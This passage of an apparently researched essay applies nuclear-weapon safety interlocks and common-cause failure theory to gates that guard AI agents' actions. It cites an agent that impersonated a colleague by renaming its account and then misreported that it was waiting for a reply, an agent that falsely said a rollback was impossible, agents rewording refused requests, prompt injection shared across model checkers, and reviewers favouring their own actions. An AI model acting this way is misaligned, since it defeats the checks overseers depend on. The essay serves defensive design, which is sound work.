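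This result assumes that each event is independent of the one before. If the five As and five Bs alternate, a live wire swinging between two contacts could reproduce the whole pattern. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that an A follows an A about as often as a B does. This makes faults in which each event depends on the previous one less likely to produce the pattern. In other faults, an event can depend on several earlier ones, and no pattern can be balanced against all such faults. To guard against these, designers make the pattern longer and follow rules drawn from experience, such as avoiding long runs and repeated strings. Spray and Cooper acknowledge that the length they chose rests partly on engineering judgment.

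Cooper adds that an accident might get past a strong link by producing a matching signal, bypassing the link electrically or breaking it mechanically. If these three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − M), where I, E and M are their respective chances. With invented values of one in ten million for I and one in 2,000 for each of the others, the total is about one in 1,000, and a longer signal pattern would barely reduce it.

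Repeated attempts raise the chance that an accident will unlock a strong link. Some strong links could be reset remotely, because crews needed to be able to reverse the command. A fault might then cause repeated attempts, so the designers multiplied the chance per attempt by the largest number of attempts they considered credible. A link that locks after one error avoids this problem. All these estimates depend on a model of what happens in accidents. Cooper notes that the requirement covers only "credible" accidents, a term that cannot be defined with mathematical precision.

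### Was it meant, and is it happening?

A weapon with two strong links needs two signals, and Spray and Cooper distinguish two sources for them. In an intent subsystem, a person enters the signal directly. In a trajectory subsystem, a person launches or drops the weapon, which generates or releases its signal only after sensors detect the resulting flight. The entered signal shows that somebody meant to use the weapon, and the flight signal shows that it is on its way to a target.

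Either condition can be true without the other. At Goldsboro the fall was real, but nobody had intended it. If an operator entered the intent signal while the weapon was still on the ground, there would be intent without flight. In the database example, the intent is the owner's wish to delete, and the separate fact is that the database has had no reads for 40 days. The owner may want to delete records that a billing program still needs, or may want to keep a database that nobody has read for months.

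The two signals must also use unrelated patterns. If they shared a pattern, a single bad connection could carry the first strong link's signal to the second. Spray and Cooper apply this rule across weapon types too, since one ship or aircraft may carry more than one type. A pattern that signals intent in one type should not signal trajectory in another.

The military did not always welcome sensors that checked whether a weapon was in flight. Sandia staff called them "goofproofers" because they protected against mistakes by the people handling the weapons. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive's (2022) account of a history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens.

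Sandia later moved away from pairing an intent signal with a flight signal. By the early 1980s, Cooper reports, its goal was "double intent", in which a person starts both signals. One advantage, according to Spray and Cooper, is that an intent subsystem does not depend on the flight or the command that begins it, whereas a trajectory subsystem makes both critical to safety. The drawback is that two intent signals do not show that the weapon has left the aircraft or launcher.

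### Protection against people

The unique signal protects against accidents. Its pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, and anyone who can send it can open the strong link. Spray and Cooper describe the safeguards at the point where the operator enters the signal as a defence against a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. They also note that encrypting the signal does not improve safety in an accident.

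Preventing unauthorised use requires a separate control. In October 1961 a Sandia report recommended coded locks and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. The locks became known as permissive action links. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens, they were meant to prevent unauthorised use of weapons deployed overseas. A permissive action link works only while its code is secret, so the people in charge must be able to restrict access to the code and change it. Designers can publish the unique signal's pattern and leave it unchanged, because publishing it doesn't make an accident more likely to produce it.

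Safeguards against accidents can still leave a weapon open to deliberate tampering. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the shields around the launch circuits and start a powered flight. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars changing hardware and procedures across the fleet. Stevens had also worried that the military's training manuals were so thorough that they taught a potential saboteur how the weapons worked.

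Many online services use a simple version of the unique signal when they ask a customer to type a database's name before deleting it. This works well against accidents because a slip of the mouse will not produce the name. But an AI agent that has decided to delete the database can read the name on the screen and type it correctly.

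## What does independence mean, and how much safety does it buy?

Fuze engineers and nuclear weapon designers both limit the chance of failure to about one in a million by requiring two safeguards that each fail no more than about one time in a thousand. If the safeguards don't fail independently, the second may still reduce the risk, but by much less than a factor of a thousand.

The chance that two events A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of B given that A has happened. The events are independent if A doesn't change the chance of B, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), holds only in that case. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment by Rausand, notes that analysts mostly have to worry about positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely.

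Suppose the gate on the database deletion has two conditions. Each misses 1 in 1,000 of the requests it should block, and a wrong deletion goes through only if both miss. The product rule gives one wrong deletion per million bad requests.

But some bad requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose both conditions catch all of the easy 99 per cent. The other 1 per cent are hard, perhaps because the database looks idle but a program reads it once or twice a year, and each condition independently misses 10 per cent of these. Each condition still misses 1 in 1,000 bad requests overall (0.01 × 0.1). The chance that both miss the same request is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 that the product rule gives.

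The two conditions in this example share no parts or data, and on any given request a miss by one has no effect on the other. But the first condition misses only hard requests, and the second misses 10 per cent of those, compared with 0.1 per cent of all requests. Adding the second condition therefore reduces wrong deletions tenfold, rather than the thousandfold its overall miss rate would suggest.

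### Why hard cases break the product rule

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derives the general rule behind this example. It analyzes N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs to one specification and the system uses the majority's answer. Supporters of the method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

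For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the difficulty of x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

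P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the product rule. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programs written in perfect isolation therefore fail together more often than the product rule predicts, unless the task has no hard parts.

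Two conditions in a gate may work quite differently, so each needs its own difficulty. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that they miss a bad request x, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

Ghanem uses this form for a program's builder and its checker. The covariance, Cov, is positive when requests that are hard for one condition tend to be hard for the other. In the example above, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so the covariance accounts for nearly all the wrong deletions.

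Programs that rarely fail can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the excess depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented population of programs that failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. Nearly 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty was uneven, reaching that rate took 17 programs.

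Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures the departure from independence. It is the rate at which two safeguards actually fail together, divided by the rate the product rule predicts:

ρ = P(both miss) / (P(A misses) × P(B misses)).

A ratio of 1 means independence, and the example has a ratio of 100. For conditions that each miss 1 in 1,000, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000. At a ratio of 1,000, the second condition misses everything the first one misses and adds no protection.

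The ratio also depends on which requests arrive. If an attacker, or an agent that keeps rewording a refused request, sends only hard ones, each condition misses 10 per cent and both miss the same 1 per cent. The ratio is then 1, which means perfect independence, yet the gate lets through 1 bad request in 100. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the miss rates, and both must be measured on requests like those the gate will receive.

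### One cause, several failures

A single fault can also disable two conditions at once. This is the main concern in functional safety, the branch of engineering that designs automatic protection for chemical plants and machinery. Rausand divides the shared cause into a root cause, the reason an item failed, and a coupling factor, the reason the failure affected several items. For example, two pressure sensors may share a pipe fitting. If solids plug the fitting, neither sensor detects a dangerous rise in pressure. The plug is the root cause, and the shared fitting is the coupling factor.

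Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities. The slides list shared design, software, staff, procedures and location, among others. In the database gate, the usage log and the backup report might both pass through one monitoring service or rely on the same administrator account.

Suppose the usage log shows no reads because its recorder has stopped, and the backup check passes because somebody pointed it at the wrong disk. Fuze engineers would call this a common-mode failure without a common cause. If one expired password had both stopped the recorder and made the backup check repeat last month's result, the failure would have a common cause. A yes-or-no condition has only one dangerous way to fail, wrongly allowing the action, so every dangerous double failure in a gate is common-mode, and designers need to look for common causes.

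Failures with a common cause need not start at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a nuclear-industry definition that covers faults existing together or within a short interval, and a space-industry definition that covers faults within the same mission. In Rausand's example, damp air in a room makes all the gas detectors more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. If a gate handles only a few dangerous requests a year, one condition could break in March and another in June without anyone noticing before the next request.

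Engineers usually estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides an item's failures into those that affect only that item and those that affect every similar item at once. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction. Applied to two conditions that each miss 1 bad request in 1,000, with β at 10 per cent, the model gives:

- shared misses: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 100 per million
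- separate misses that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000008, or 0.8 per million

The total is about 101 per million, nearly all of it from the shared part. A third condition of the same kind would reduce the separate part almost to zero but leave the shared part unchanged, so the total would fall only from 100.8 to 100.0 per million. Halving each condition's failure probability, with β unchanged, would halve the total, whereas the product rule predicts that it would fall to a quarter.

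A β of 10 per cent is high but not unusual. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. According to Rausand, the answers give values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the part of a system that makes the decision, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the parts that carry the decision out. Even at 0.5 per cent, two conditions that each miss 1 in 1,000 would both miss about 6 in a million.

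The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a cause disables either one item or all of them. It cannot represent a cause that disables two out of three, so it understates the value of a third condition. Its values come from checklists and expert judgment as well as failure records. Failure records for software are sparse, which is one reason Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the model for software in digital control systems. Their version focuses on software features that could make redundant components fail together.

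### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs to one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each program got a different set because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

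Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results for each input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The published test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

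About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first also failed on all of those 37. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them doesn't explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other tasks. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

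Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They kept the same specification, 200-test entry requirement and million inputs. Five agent systems running 23 models made 69 attempts in three programming languages, producing 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Of these, 27 never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent.

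Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared across languages and suppliers. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

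The observed count of 429 is 3.7 times the expected 115.36, but this ratio can understate how strongly failures coincide in a typical pair of programs. An input counts once in the 429 whether it defeats two programs or 18, and one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, raises the expected count. The published totals fit exactly if 18 programs shared the same 419 failing inputs. In that case, a randomly chosen pair would fail together on about 57 inputs per million, roughly 550 times as often as the programs' separate failure rates predict. The same calculation for the students' programs gives 13 per million, about 36 times the prediction.

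Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that voting helped. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote among three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, whose failures account for more than half of the single-program average.

The experiment used one task and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, it measured how often a program or a vote passed every test for a problem. The rate rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for votes among three and 91% for votes among five.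 These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%.

Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. But no mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a pass rate of 0.98 alone, while its strongest pairing reached 0.97. Joint failures were more common on hard inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance would predict was 65.9 per cent on ordinary tests and 71.8 per cent on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

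Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that failure counts don't always reveal a shared cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same error. They relied on overall figures, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. The coincident-failure ratio may therefore be low on one set of tests but higher on another that triggers the same error in more of the programs.

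The study did not include the largest models available. Among those it tested, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models may do better in mixed groups. This trend did not appear among programs from the same model, which still tended to fail together even when the model was strong.

### From a vote to a gate

These experiments measured votes, in which two wrong programs out of three are enough to produce a wrong answer, but a gate wrongly permits an action only if every condition fails. Littlewood and colleagues analyse a reactor protection system with the same logic. Either of its two channels can shut down the plant, so the plant is in danger only if both fail on the same occasion.

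The table roughly estimates average failures per million inputs from the published failure counts, over all possible combinations of programs. The figures for pairs and trios in the second row assume the 18 programs with shared failures described above.

| Experiment | One program | Two-of-three vote | Both of a pair | All three of a trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | 13 | 1.1 |
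| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 57 | 20 |

If the students' programs had been conditions in a gate, adding a second would have cut false permissions by a factor of about 54, and adding a third would have cut them by another factor of 12. For the agents' programs, the factors would have been about 7 and 3. If the programs had failed independently, each addition would have cut the rate by a factor of more than a thousand. The third program helps more here than in the beta-factor model, because the shared mistakes affected many programs but not all.

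A unanimous rule also avoids a weakness of voting that Eckhardt and Lee identified. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some inputs, a larger vote is more likely to get those inputs wrong, because the majority is usually mistaken. Under a unanimous rule, an error gets through only if every program fails, so adding programs always helps. Five programs would all fail on such an input about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵).

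Independence between conditions reduces false permissions but increases false refusals, because any one condition can block a good request by mistake. If each of three conditions independently refuses 2 per cent of good requests, the gate refuses 5.9 per cent of them (1 − 0.98³). If all three always refuse the same requests, the gate refuses only 2 per cent.

The exact factors do not carry over to a gate. All the programs in an experiment answered the same question from the same input, whereas a gate's conditions can check different things using information from different sources. There is evidence that different inputs help even when the program is the same. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. This arrangement survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appear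 only in a particular state and the two machines were rarely in the same state. But the protection depends on the fault. When researchers slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, the chance of failing again ranged from zero to 99 per cent.

A shared specification is a problem for gates too. If a company's policy wrongly classifies a database as disposable after 40 days without a read, a condition that checks the log and one that checks compliance with the policy will both pass a deletion that should not happen. Both conditions would be working correctly, but the rule behind them is wrong, and only a check that does not assume the rule is right can catch the mistake.

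### Doing better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separate teams can at best achieve independence, and only when all inputs are equally hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative. When it is, two safeguards fail together less often than the product rule predicts, and their coincident-failure ratio is below 1.

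The two-condition example shows how different the methods have to be. For each condition, 1 per cent of bad requests are hard, and the condition misses 10 per cent of those. Let f be the fraction of the first condition's hard requests that are also hard for the second. The chance that both conditions miss a bad request is then f/10,000, and the ratio of this to the chance under independence is 100 × f. If the two sets of hard requests are unrelated, f is 1 per cent and the ratio is 1. Even an overlap of 10 per cent gives a ratio of 10. The conditions do better than independence only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

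Conditions are most likely to catch each other's errors when they check different kinds of fact. A usage log is likely to miss a program that reads the database once a year, but the person responsible for the data may well remember that the annual tax return depends on it. That person might confuse two databases with similar names, but the log for the database named in the command would show that it was busy. Engineers call this functional diversity. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles.

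Changing the tools while keeping the same approach achieves less. Ron and colleagues varied the agent system, the model and the programming language, but the programs still shared the circle mistake, so they concluded that these changes were not the same as using fundamentally different methods.

Keeping teams apart to make their work more diverse can also do harm. Airbus used different software versions in the A320's flight controls, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Diversity would have protected against errors by individual teams but made an error in the requirements they shared more likely to go uncorrected.

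Ghanem proposes testing whether two safeguards are independent, or better than independent, by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. The equivalent for a gate is to collect bad requests that one condition let through and count how many the other catches. This becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates demanded of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

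## Which signals are independent of a software agent?

An artillery shell cannot produce its own launch acceleration, so its lock can use that acceleration as evidence of a launch. A software agent, however, can write most of what a software gate is likely to read. It can open a ticket, edit a log, fill in a form, or call another model and choose the text that model reviews. With administrator rights, it can also create and rename accounts.

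*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent gave itself a colleague's name for no apparent gain. The agent had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated software company, where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A gate that required a message from Alex Turner but checked only the sender's name would have accepted one from the agent.

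### Three questions

The rules that fuze engineers use to choose signs of launch carry over to software as three questions about any signal:

- Could the agent produce it?
- Could one corrupted input produce it together with another signal that the gate relies on?
- Would it also be present when the action is wrong?

The question about the agent extends Fowler's warning against signs that result from the weapon's own action. The question about a corrupted input is based on the case in which a stray voltage satisfied two inputs at once. The last question restates the principle that a sign of launch should occur at no other time in the fuze's life.

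A condition's miss rate is the chance that its signal is present when the action is wrong. If a signal accompanies 99 per cent of right actions and 95 per cent of wrong ones, requiring it blocks one wrong action in twenty. A miss rate measured on past requests is no longer a guide to future ones once the agent can produce the signal and needs it to finish a task.

An agent's stated reasons and confidence do badly on all three questions. They come from the same process that chose the action, so whatever misled the agent about the action will usually affect its reasons too. Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible with the same certainty it showed about everything else, but the rollback worked.

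A ticket or log that the agent can edit is not an independent signal, because the agent may have written the entry "approved for deletion" itself. A ticket becomes useful if a person wrote it before the agent started work and the agent cannot change it, because the evidence then comes from that person.

### Asking the same model again

Many systems have a model review an action before it runs, and the reviewer is often the model that proposed it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role. The same action appeared either as material from a user in a new conversation or as the model's own output earlier in a continuing conversation. The models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

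In tests on code fixes, a model had a 0.99 chance of rating a working fix above a faulty one when it did the rating in a new conversation. The chance fell to 0.92 when the model had written the fix in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action.

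Neither telling the model that it had written the action nor letting it reason longer changed the bias much. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a gate can remove much of it by calling the reviewer in a new conversation without the agent's history. Developers can easily miss the problem because most tests of reviewers use actions that the model didn't produce, and the bias is weak or absent for those.

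A new conversation does not give the model any new knowledge. If it failed to consider that an annual tax program reads the old database, it will probably fail to consider it again. Repeating the call many times adds less than the number of calls suggests. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined the mistakes that an automatic checker made on groups of eight answers, each group sampled from one small model in response to a single question. Within a group, the checker's mistakes had a correlation of 0.53. The usual formula for the effective number of independent samples then gives

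8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7,

so eight answers carried less information than two independent ones would have. The correlation was highest for answers with a complicated structure, such as fractions and intervals, and close to zero for those that differed only in formatting.

Earlier studies also reported that models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four of these studies with an added control. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it has already failed that question. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model and measured how often the judge picked it over the right answer.

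On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had favoured its own inferior answers 43.5 per cent of the time on a helpfulness test, and about 23 percentage points of that still remained after the correction.

This result affects how to fix a gate more than how risky the gate is. If the judge passes a bad action because the question is too hard for it, hiding who proposed the action will not help, since the agent and the judge will still fail on the same hard cases.

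The form of the question may also matter. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found no self-preference when models answered yes-or-no questions against explicit compliance criteria. A likely explanation is that a checklist leaves models less room to favor a familiar style, though the result still needs replication, according to the paper. Either way, "Does any scheduled program refer to this database?" is a better question for a reviewer than "Is this deletion safe?"

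### A model from another company

A model from a different supplier may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

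A gate can have a second model work out its own answer and block the action if the two answers differ. If the models agree 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the comparison exposes only two in five of those errors. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in models used as judges. The judges marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves.

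On the 14,042 questions, a shared developer added only 2.2 percentage points to two models' agreement. The fitted model predicts 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the other set, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared architecture 7.6, and higher accuracy 5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if they are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

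κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the simple case above, an observed agreement of 91 per cent would give 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model assigns to each option.

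Nine models then judged the free-text answers of 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since a strong judge resembles other strong models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model by Meta. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

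In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, the best available checker may be among the least independent of the best available agent. But the study shows only a correlation, measured on multiple-choice questions with models that are now old, and Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the stronger models in their experiment.

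*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also points towards more diversity. Three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked whether agents' work met written criteria, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. Whether this overlap is more than independence would produce depends on how often each model erred. If overlap is the number of shared errors divided by all the errors that either model made, two independent models that each err on 28 per cent of items would have an overlap of about 16.1 per cent. If each model errs on only 10 per cent of items, the same overlap would mean that they err together 2.8 times as often as independence predicts.

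The models also erred in different directions. On coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, treating optional conditions as required. In a gate, a strict reviewer's errors block good actions, so they cannot combine with a lenient reviewer's errors to let a bad action through. A team choosing two reviewers should therefore compare only the bad actions that each one passes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with a review by another company's model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new conversations found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so part of the gain may come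 from that model's skill. A cheap outside model did no better than Opus 4.6. Many of the same-model records lack raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was doubtful.

In a test closer to a working gate, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared agents restricted only by permissions with agents that also faced fixed rules and a model checker. The added checks reduced high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers excluded. One agent's checker was originally the same model as the agent. When a larger model from another company replaced that checker, the error rate was 2.1 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from a 10.0-point reduction to a 5.9-point increase. With 48 scenarios and one run, the test was too small to tell whether the replacement helped.

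This evidence suggests that a checker from another company is worth having, but the protection it adds depends more on the particular pair of models than on which companies made them. Among the faulty launch programs that Ron and colleagues compared, 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent system had identical failures, against 55 per cent of pairs from different systems. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, votes among five programs from one pair of models achieved 69 per cent of the gain that independence would have given, while votes among five from another pair were less reliable than an average single program.

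### Six kinds of sharing

Ghanem distinguishes six things that two checks can share, wholly or partly: the training data; the model's lineage, such as a common base model; the training procedure and the vendor behind it; the tools and context; the method of checking; and the standard applied. These distinctions help explain why changing suppliers achieves so little.

A second call to the agent's own model usually shares all six. A model from another vendor has a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but it has probably learned from much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It found that at least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable and that all nine models made broadly the same coding errors.

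Two models from different companies may also share software, instructions and a search tool. If that tool returns an outdated page saying that nobody uses the old database, both models read it, even though they come from different companies. Giving the checker its own source of facts helps address this problem.

Ordinary code, such as a program that counts reads in a log, does not rely on a learned impression of what a disused database looks like, so it cannot repeat an agent's mistake of that kind. But the program and the agent may apply the same company policy, and an error in the policy would then affect both. Ghanem argues that only the party whose needs the policy serves can say whether the policy is right.

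Ghanem suggests comparing mistakes on a set of known flaws to detect shared lineage, hiding authorship to detect a preference for the vendor's own models, and auditing configurations to find shared tools. These measurements need to be repeated whenever either model changes and done separately for each type of flaw, since two checks may be independent on one type but not on another. Ghanem's claim that vendor names predict joint failure poorly still needs a direct test.

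### Planted text as a common cause

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that an agent reads as material for its task and then follows as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so an outsider who adds a sentence to the data may be able to direct the model. In functional safety terms, the planted sentence is the root cause of the failure, and the coupling factor is that several models read it.

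Suppose that two model checkers each miss 1 in 1,000 ordinary bad requests, and that 1 per cent of bad requests come from a document with planted instructions. Both checkers read the document, and each independently follows the instructions half the time. Each checker then misses about 0.6 per cent of all bad requests. Both miss the same request about 1 time in 400 (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is about 70 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

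A third model that reads the document would improve this only to 1 in 800. A crude rule that misses one bad request in ten but uses nothing from the document would improve it to 1 in 4,000. The rule is far less accurate than the third model on ordinary requests, but it adds five times as much protection because the planted text has no effect on it.

The harm can be greater when the model that followed misleading text also reviews the result. Khullar and colleagues put misleading comments into code files and kept the cases where a model followed them and wrote insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the code when reviewing it as its own earlier output than when reviewing it in a new conversation.

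A gate can reduce the checker's exposure to planted text by giving it only the exact command and facts the gate collected itself, not the documents the agent read, though the checker then loses some context. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request from outside reviewers made almost no difference to the strongest reviewer and slightly raised the scores of the other two, but Song did not test the differences for significance. Planted text can also reach a person if the approval screen shows a summary the agent wrote after reading that text.

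### Rules and records

A fixed rule checked by ordinary code gives the same result for the same input, however persuasive the agent's explanation. The agent cannot make the check pass unless it can edit the rule or supply the facts it checks. But a rule covers only what somebody wrote into it, so one written for database commands would have missed the volume deletion at PocketOS. Ghanem identifies the weakness of such tools as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence.

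Some requirements cannot be written as rules. Code can check that a backup is less than a day old, but deciding whether the business still needs the records takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined whether models could tell these two kinds of requirement apart, using 73 requirements from a working credit agent. Every model tended to classify requirements that call for judgment as ones it could check mechanically. The estimates are rough because only 24 of the requirements called for judgment, but they support having people classify requirements in advance instead of leaving this to the model when it is about to act.

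A rule also needs facts that the agent did not supply. The best source is usually the system of record, the system that holds the authoritative version of a fact. For database usage, that is the database server's log. The gate should read the log directly, with its own credentials, and ignore any figure in the agent's request.

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, states the principle for systems that answer questions about company data: a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers but never the value it returns. For agents, the equivalent is that such a component may influence which action the agent proposes but never which action runs. Wu based the design on a system built at Apple between 2021 and 2024. The paper gives no accuracy figures for it, so it is better evidence for the reasoning than for the size of the benefit. This design also limits coverage,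 because the system declines any request that its fixed part cannot express.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to make the comparison automatic. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. A model classified the runs after reading each in full. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such a comparison would have stopped a good run. But the results suggest that agents often continue despite having contradicting evidence, whereas a gate with a fixed comparison would stop.

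Even when a gate reads a signal directly, the agent can affect the signal if it can change what the gate reads. Suppose the agent, as part of the move to the new system, switches off the billing program that used the old database. Forty days later, the server's log accurately shows no reads, but this is because the agent switched off the program, which the company may still need. A gate can allow for this by counting only the time before the agent's first change, or by checking which programs had access to the database as well as which ones used it.

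### Signals from outside the software

Elapsed time is easy to make independent of the agent. If the gate runs its own clock and starts it when it receives the exact request, the agent can only wait. But every wrong request will also pass once the time is up, so the delay by itself has a miss rate of 100 per cent. It helps by giving somebody else time to object, and it adds nothing if nobody learns of the request.

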